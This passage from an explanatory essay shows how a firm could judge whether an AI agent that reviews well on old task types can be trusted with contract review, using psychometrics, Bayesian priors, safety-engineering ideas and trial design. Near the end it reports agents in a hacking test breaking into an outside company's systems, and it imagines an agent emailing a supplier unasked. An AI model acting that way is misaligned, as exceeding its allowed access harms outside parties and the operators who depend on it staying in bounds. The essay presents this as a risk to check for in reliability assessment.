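The ratings alone gave the best predictions, and adding embeddings made them worse. The improvement over the average success rate was 0.125 on SWE-bench Pro, with a 95% interval from 0.10 to 0.15. On GSO it was 0.105, with a wider interval from 0.04 to 0.17. *Agent psychometrics* calls the predicted difficulties a "coarse first estimate" that benchmark designers should refine once they have some real results.

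Even these scores may be too high for the firm's purposes. The language models saw the solutions when they made the ratings. The new benchmark also still consisted of software tasks, and SWE-bench Pro uses much the same format as SWE-bench Verified, which was in the training data. For GSO, the researchers reworded some of the rating scales by hand, because a scale about bugs doesn't suit a task without a bug. The scales would need far more rewording for contracts, and nobody would know in advance whether a reworded scale should get the same weight as the original.

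Predicting how a new agent would do on familiar tasks turned out to be much easier. The method splits an agent's ability into two parts, one for the model and one for the scaffold, and adds them:

θ(agent) = θ(model) + θ(scaffold)

This lets the researchers predict results for a new combination of model and scaffold, provided they have seen the model in another scaffold and the scaffold with another model. On such combinations, AUROC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench, close to the ceilings of 0.95 and 0.94. Using only each task's success rate among other agents gave 0.85 and 0.84. Results from other agents on the same tasks are therefore much more useful for prediction than descriptions of the tasks.

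The split also gives a rough idea of how much a scaffold could matter. The method estimates an ability of 3.33 for Claude Opus 4.6, −0.71 for the Claude Code scaffold and 0.73 for the Terminus KIRA scaffold. On a task of difficulty 2.9, about the average for GSO, the model would have a 43% chance of success in Claude Code and a 76% chance in Terminus KIRA.

However, the individual scaffold scores are uncertain. Of the 72 scaffolds, 46 appear only once in the data, so the method can't reliably separate their effect on success from the model's. Claude Code's low score is based only on Terminal-Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5 did better in four other scaffolds than in Claude Code. This seems to conflict with the view of the software engineers who credited Claude Code with much of the progress in AI coding during 2025, though success on a benchmark may not match usefulness in daily work.

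Adding the two parts also assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. The researchers tried several other formulas, and none predicted better than addition, but they warn that this may change as companies train models together with their own scaffolds. The method also cannot predict results for a completely new model, which is what a firm usually gets when it upgrades its agent.

### Choosing tasks that reveal the most

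Once the difficulties of a set of tasks are known, the researchers can estimate a new agent's ability from a small number of them. They use computerised adaptive testing, in which each answer determines the next question. The method keeps a running estimate of the agent's ability and always picks the task with the highest value of

p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of success. The value is highest when p is 50%, because a success on a very easy task or a failure on a very hard one is no surprise and barely changes the estimate.

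*Agent psychometrics* tested this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 new combinations of model and scaffold. Adding the estimates for an agent's model and scaffold predicted its ability with an average error of 0.79 before it had attempted any task. An error of that size could turn a true 50% chance of success into a predicted 31% or 69%. Without this initial estimate, it took about 10 randomly chosen tasks to reach the same accuracy. By about 40 tasks, the methods had converged because the agent's own results outweighed everything else.

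The firm could use the same idea after replacing its scaffold. On the old record, p(1 − p) is about 0.19 for a spreadsheet and 0.02 for an invoice, so under the Rasch model, testing the new agent on one spreadsheet gives roughly as much information about its ability as testing it on eight invoices. However, the method works only for tasks of known difficulty, and the firm can't estimate the difficulty of contracts because it has no results from any agent on them.

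## Testing an agent on a new task type before relying on it

Difficulty scales and demand ratings can give the manager a first guess at how well her agent will review contracts, but she needs actual reviews by the agent to check it. If the lawyer has time to check 20 reviews, the manager has to choose which contracts to use, agree with the lawyer on what makes a review acceptable, and decide how much weight to give the 200 older tasks. Engineers who assess reactor controls, aircraft and self-driving cars have argued for decades about how much past operation should count towards a new use, and their methods can help her.

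### Fixing the agent and describing the work

The trial should use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions the firm plans to use afterwards, because changing any of them could make the results out of date. If the supplier is about to replace the model, the firm would do better to wait and test the new one.

The manager then needs a description of the firm's contract work. Software engineers use an operational profile, which lists the kinds of demand that users make on a system and how often each occurs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to language models. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another, so a wrong guess about how often each kind of work occurs could badly distort the reliability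 estimate.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) suggests dividing an agent's work by features that predict difficulty, such as task type, input difficulty and available evidence, until the tasks in each group are about equally hard. A usage log then shows how often each group comes up. Suppose 60% of a firm's contracts last year were routine (short, typed and from a regular supplier), 25% were long with many cross-references, and 15% were unusual, such as scanned documents or contracts under foreign law. The firm should also check what its files omit, because the hardest contracts may be missing if they went straight to an outside law firm.

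The manager should also look for the old task types whose demands are most like those of contracts. Spreadsheets are probably the closest, because both require tracking many items at once. The agent scored 75% on spreadsheets, its worst result, which is a reason to start from an estimate below 90%.

Before testing the agent, the lawyer should write down what makes a review acceptable. She might tolerate a needless flag but not a missed clause on liability or payment. If she sets the standard after reading the agent's work, she may adjust it to fit what the agent did.

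### What past operation may count for

Makers of safety systems often argue that a product is "proven in use" because it has worked well elsewhere. In *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Graydon (2013) calls this an argument by analogy, which concludes that the product will work in a new situation because it worked in a similar one. The strength of the argument depends on how similar the two situations are.

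Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, operating experience counts only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, defend the strict reading with an example. A particular combination of inputs switches some software into a maintenance mode, in which it stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records of normal use don't contain that combination. If a new customer's data occasionally do, the software will fail repeatedly, even though the two uses differ in only one respect.

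Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, reply that the rule may be too strict. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant evidence. It should count for less, though it is hard to work out how much less.

The strict rule would give the firm's log no weight on contracts, while pooling all the results would give it the weight of 200 contract reviews. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) criticises this "all-or-nothing" choice and proposes a compromise for self-driving cars, based on conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior, a complete statement of what the assessor believed before the test. The conservative version requires only a few beliefs that she can defend, and gives the least favourable result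 among all the priors consistent with them.

In one worked example, a car has driven through the winter without failure and will now drive in summer. The assessor wants to show that it fails in at most one in 1,000 driving scenarios. She is 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 in each season. She is also 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter, because dangerous scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, her confidence in the claim is at least 84.4% if she ignores the winter record and at least 89.9% if she includes 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones, and more winter driving would barely raise her confidence.

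The firm can't just copy this method, because it depends on a good reason to think the new work is no harder than the old. The manager has no such reason for contracts, and the lawyer thinks they are harder. The manager's prior, worth 15 contract reviews at 90%, is another compromise. The manager based it on how much results varied across the five old types, not on a claim that contracts are easy.

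### Choosing the contracts and checking the reviews

If the firm knows its mix of contracts, it can choose randomly within each kind in the real proportions, which gives 12 routine contracts, five long ones and three unusual ones. The overall success rate then needs no reweighting, but three unusual contracts are too few to learn much about how well the agent handles that kind.

A firm that expects its mix of tasks to change could test the agent on similar numbers of each kind. Bishop points out in the discussion *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"* that a radically different pattern of use can greatly increase a system's failure rate, but an estimate from tests deliberately spread evenly across uses is much less sensitive to such changes. Ordinary operation rarely covers the different uses so evenly.

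The firm could also include more hard contracts in the trial than it normally gets. Salako and colleagues show that the agent should then do at least as well on the normal mix as it did in the trial, provided its success rate on each kind of contract is the same in both. They warn that people may misjudge which cases are hard for the system. This is a serious risk with an uneven agent, because the lawyer might fill the trial with long contracts when the agent actually struggles with two-page scans.

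The statistics also assume that the checker notices every failure and raises no false alarms, as Ladkin and Littlewood stress. The lawyer should therefore review each contract herself before looking at the agent's list. If she reads the agent's review first, a fluent summary may cause her to overlook a clause the agent missed. A second lawyer could check a few of the same contracts to show how often two experts disagree.

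### Updating and deciding

Suppose the trial gives these results:

| Kind of contract | In the trial | Acceptable reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 12 | 10 |
| Long | 5 | 3 |
| Unusual | 3 | 1 |
| All | 20 | 14 |

A prior worth 15 tasks at 90% acts like 13.5 earlier successes and 1.5 earlier failures. The updated estimate is

(13.5 + 14)/(15 + 20) = 78.6%

If the manager treats all 200 old tasks as equivalent to contracts, she gets (180 + 14)/(200 + 20), or 88.2%.

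To decide, she needs to know what successes and failures are worth. Suppose a successful review saves 1 unit, the cost of the lawyer's time on one contract, and an undetected failure costs 5 units. With a success rate of p, the expected gain from each contract handed over is

p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

If a success saves s and an undetected failure loses c, handing over the work breaks even on average when the agent's success rate p is c/(s + c). For example, if a failure loses five times what a success saves, handing over the work has a positive expected value when p is above 5/6, or 83.3%.

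| How the old record counts | Estimated success rate | Expected gain per contract | Decision | Successes in 20 needed to hand over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (one success and one failure as a neutral start) | 68.2% | −0.91 | Keep with the lawyer | 18 |
| As 15 contract reviews | 78.6% | −0.29 | Keep with the lawyer | 16 |
| As 200 contract reviews | 88.2% | +0.29 | Hand over | 4 |

The last column is a strong reason not to treat the old tasks as equivalent. A manager who treated them that way would hand over contracts even if the agent had failed 16 of the 20 reviews, because the trial would barely change her estimate.

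With 14 successes in 20, the agent's estimated success rate would reach break-even only if the log counted for at least 40 contract reviews. That isn't impossible, since the estimate of 15 is very uncertain. But the agent's 70% success rate on these 20 reviews is lower than its rate on any of the old types, which suggests that its reliability varies more between types than the log showed. If so, the log should count for fewer than 15 reviews.

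Sometimes the choice of prior makes no difference. If an undetected failure cost 2 units, the break-even rate would be 67% and the firm would hand over contracts under any of the three estimates. At 20 units it would be 95%, and the firm would keep them. The manager should therefore estimate the costs before arguing about the prior. The 5-unit cost is also an average. One missed liability clause could cost more than a hundred minor slips combined, and a trial of 20 contracts gives little evidence about such rare mistakes.

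She could also hand over only the routine contracts. For these, the same prior and 10 successes in 12 give (13.5 + 10)/(15 + 12), or 87%, which is above break-even. But she would be choosing this group after seeing that it did best, and the estimate still depends heavily on the old record. With the neutral start, it would be only 79%. Testing the agent on ten more routine contracts would help. If it got nine right, the estimate would be 88% with the old record and 83% with the neutral start, so her decision would depend much less on how she weighs the invoices.

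### Trials without a useful prior

A manager who gives the agent's track record no weight can still calculate how many successes in a row would be convincing. An agent with a true success rate of r has a probability of rⁿ of succeeding n times in a row. To be 95% confident that the agent's reliability is above r, the manager needs to see enough successes in a row that rⁿ is 5% or less.

| Reliability to support | Contracts needed with no failures | Contracts needed with one failure |
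|---|---|---|
| 83.3% (break-even) | 17 | 27 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

Ladkin and Littlewood give similar figures for safety software, where the usual rule is that the number of failure-free tests needed is three divided by the failure rate one wants to rule out.

The last two rows set a higher standard than the firm needs at its current costs. The break-even rate would be 95% if an undetected failure cost 19 times what a success saves, and 99% if it cost 99 times as much as a success saves. A zero-failure test also rejects many good agents. An agent that gets 97% of contracts right has only a 17% chance of 59 straight successes.

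These numbers hold only if each contract is a separate test. If 59 contracts come from three suppliers who each use one template, the agent may have faced only three separate tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) finds that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. A companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), reports that a run without failures sometimes gives less confidence than a run with a few. One plausible reason is that tests that keep repeating the same easy case would also produce a perfect run.

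### Whether the statistics apply to software

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject much of this approach. Software fails when it meets a condition its developers handled wrongly, whereas metal parts wear out at measurable rates. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. They also cite the Ariane 5 rocket, where a small change in use from Ariane 4 had a catastrophic effect on the software. In their view, any change to the software restarts the count of failure-free hours unless someone can justify keeping the old data.

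Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, answer that these are examples of misuse. If a program's behaviour depends on the date, the test needs to sample the dates when people will use it. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, similarly argues that the examples don't meet the statistical model's conditions. Littlewood and Strigini agree that testing can't show in advance that aircraft software fails less than once in a billion hours. But the main protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station was allowed to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that it met this limit.

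The reply is convincing for the firm's purposes, because a target of 83% or even 99% is far lower than Sizewell's. The firm also has few alternatives. Aviation regulators rely on evidence that developers followed strict methods, but Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that machine learning undermines the established ways of verifying conventional software, which leaves trials as the main evidence. However, Daniels and Tudor's point about changes matters even more for agents, since a firm may replace an agent's model several times a year.

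### How a trial can mislead

If the firm had tested the agent on 20 routine contracts because they were at the top of the pile, the agent would probably have succeeded on about 17. The estimate would then have been 87%, and the firm might have given the agent every kind of contract.

A checker who misses errors has a similar effect. If the lawyer notices only three failures in four, there were probably about eight failures rather than the six she found, and the estimate would fall from 78.6% to 73%. The firm could measure how often she misses errors by adding known ones to a few of the agent's reviews, without telling her which reviews.

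An update partway through the trial is harder to deal with. If the new version only fixes known faults, Salako and colleagues would let an assessor treat it as probably no worse than the old one, with confidence that depends on how often such fixes have made things worse. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work on cars in which driving before an update can support claims when there is little driving after it. A new language model rarely changes only known faults, so the manager should be reluctant to combine results from before and after the update.

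The lawyer can test the new agent with less work by having it review the first contracts. She has already reviewed them herself, so she only needs to compare its lists with her own. The firm must make sure the agent has no access to her reviews. If staff have adjusted the prompts to fix mistakes on those contracts, they also need to test the agent on some new contracts.

Counting successes also leaves out anything the agent did that nobody asked for. According to METR, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company outside the test. In the firm's trial, an agent that listed every departure correctly but also emailed a supplier about a clause would score a success. The firm should therefore check the record of files opened, messages sent and changes made, and treat an unauthorised action as a reason to stop, however good the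 reviews are. Removing the agent's access to email would prevent it from emailing suppliers, as long as the firm doesn't restore that access after the trial.

### Sampling after the handover

A firm can hand over the work in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this can work for a new aircraft. Before the aircraft enters service, regulators need enough confidence to cover only the first six months of flying with a small fleet. If those months pass without failure, that record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six months.

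Bishop and colleagues calculate how confident an assessor can be about future driving after a period without mishaps. If she begins 90% confident that a self-driving system has no dangerous design faults, then after that period she can be about 94% confident that there will be no mishaps over five times as much further driving. A fleet growing at a steady rate would cover that distance in only about one and a half times the period already passed, and doubling the rate of production would shorten the time further.

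The formula doesn't suit the contract agent, which has already failed six times, but the reasoning about growth still applies. If the firm goes from 10 contracts a month to 100, a month of good results at the old volume covers only as many contracts as the agent will review in about three days at the new one. It would be safer to increase the number in stages, with the lawyer checking every review at first and a smaller share later.

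She should choose the later checks at random, because the agent's stated confidence is too weak a guide to which reviews she can skip. When she checks a contract, the firm loses the saving on it but catches any failure, so checking one contract in ten reduces the expected gain by a tenth. If the agent gets 90% of routine contracts right, the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.36 units per contract.

Such light checking is slow to reveal a problem. Suppose an update lowers the success rate to 70%. The lawyer would find her first failure after about 33 contracts on average, and by then she would have missed about nine others. One failure also wouldn't surprise her if she believed the agent was still right 90% of the time. After any change to the agent, she should go back to checking every review for a while.

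### Whether the trial uses up the saving

The firm consulted the log because checking contracts is expensive. If the firm still has to check dozens of them, the log seems to have saved it nothing.

One reply is that the firm runs a trial once and benefits on every later contract. A trial takes at most 1 unit of the lawyer's time per contract. If the agent's true success rate is 90%, the firm would recover the time spent on a 20-contract trial after 50 more contracts. It would take about 85 more contracts to recover the time spent on a 59-contract trial of an agent that is right 95% of the time, and nearly 320 for a 299-contract trial of an agent that is right 99% of the time.

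The trial can add much less work than this, because the lawyer has to review those contracts anyway. If the agent works on the same ones in parallel, the extra work is mainly comparing her list with the agent's. If this takes ten minutes for a contract that takes 30 minutes to review, the 20-contract trial adds about 7 units of work and makes up for that after 17 contracts. Running the agent probably costs little compared with the lawyer's time. *Agent psychometrics* puts the cost of running the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500.

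This reply fails for a firm that signs few contracts. At 30 a year, the longest trial would take ten years, and the firm's agent would change many times before then. The firm could run a small trial and give the agent only routine work, or leave contracts with the lawyer.

The manager's prior makes the objection stronger. At 90%, it is already above the break-even rate, so she could hand over contracts without a trial. A trial would change her decision only if the agent got 15 or fewer of 20 contracts right, and the chance of that would be only about 11% if the prior were right. A manager who fully believed the prior would have little reason to pay for a trial unless she expected several hundred contracts.

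But that prior doesn't account for the firm having held contracts back. If she starts at 80% instead, with the same weight of 15 tasks, the agent is below break-even before the trial and would need 18 successes in 20 to get the work. The trial is worth running mainly because she can't tell from the log which starting point is right.
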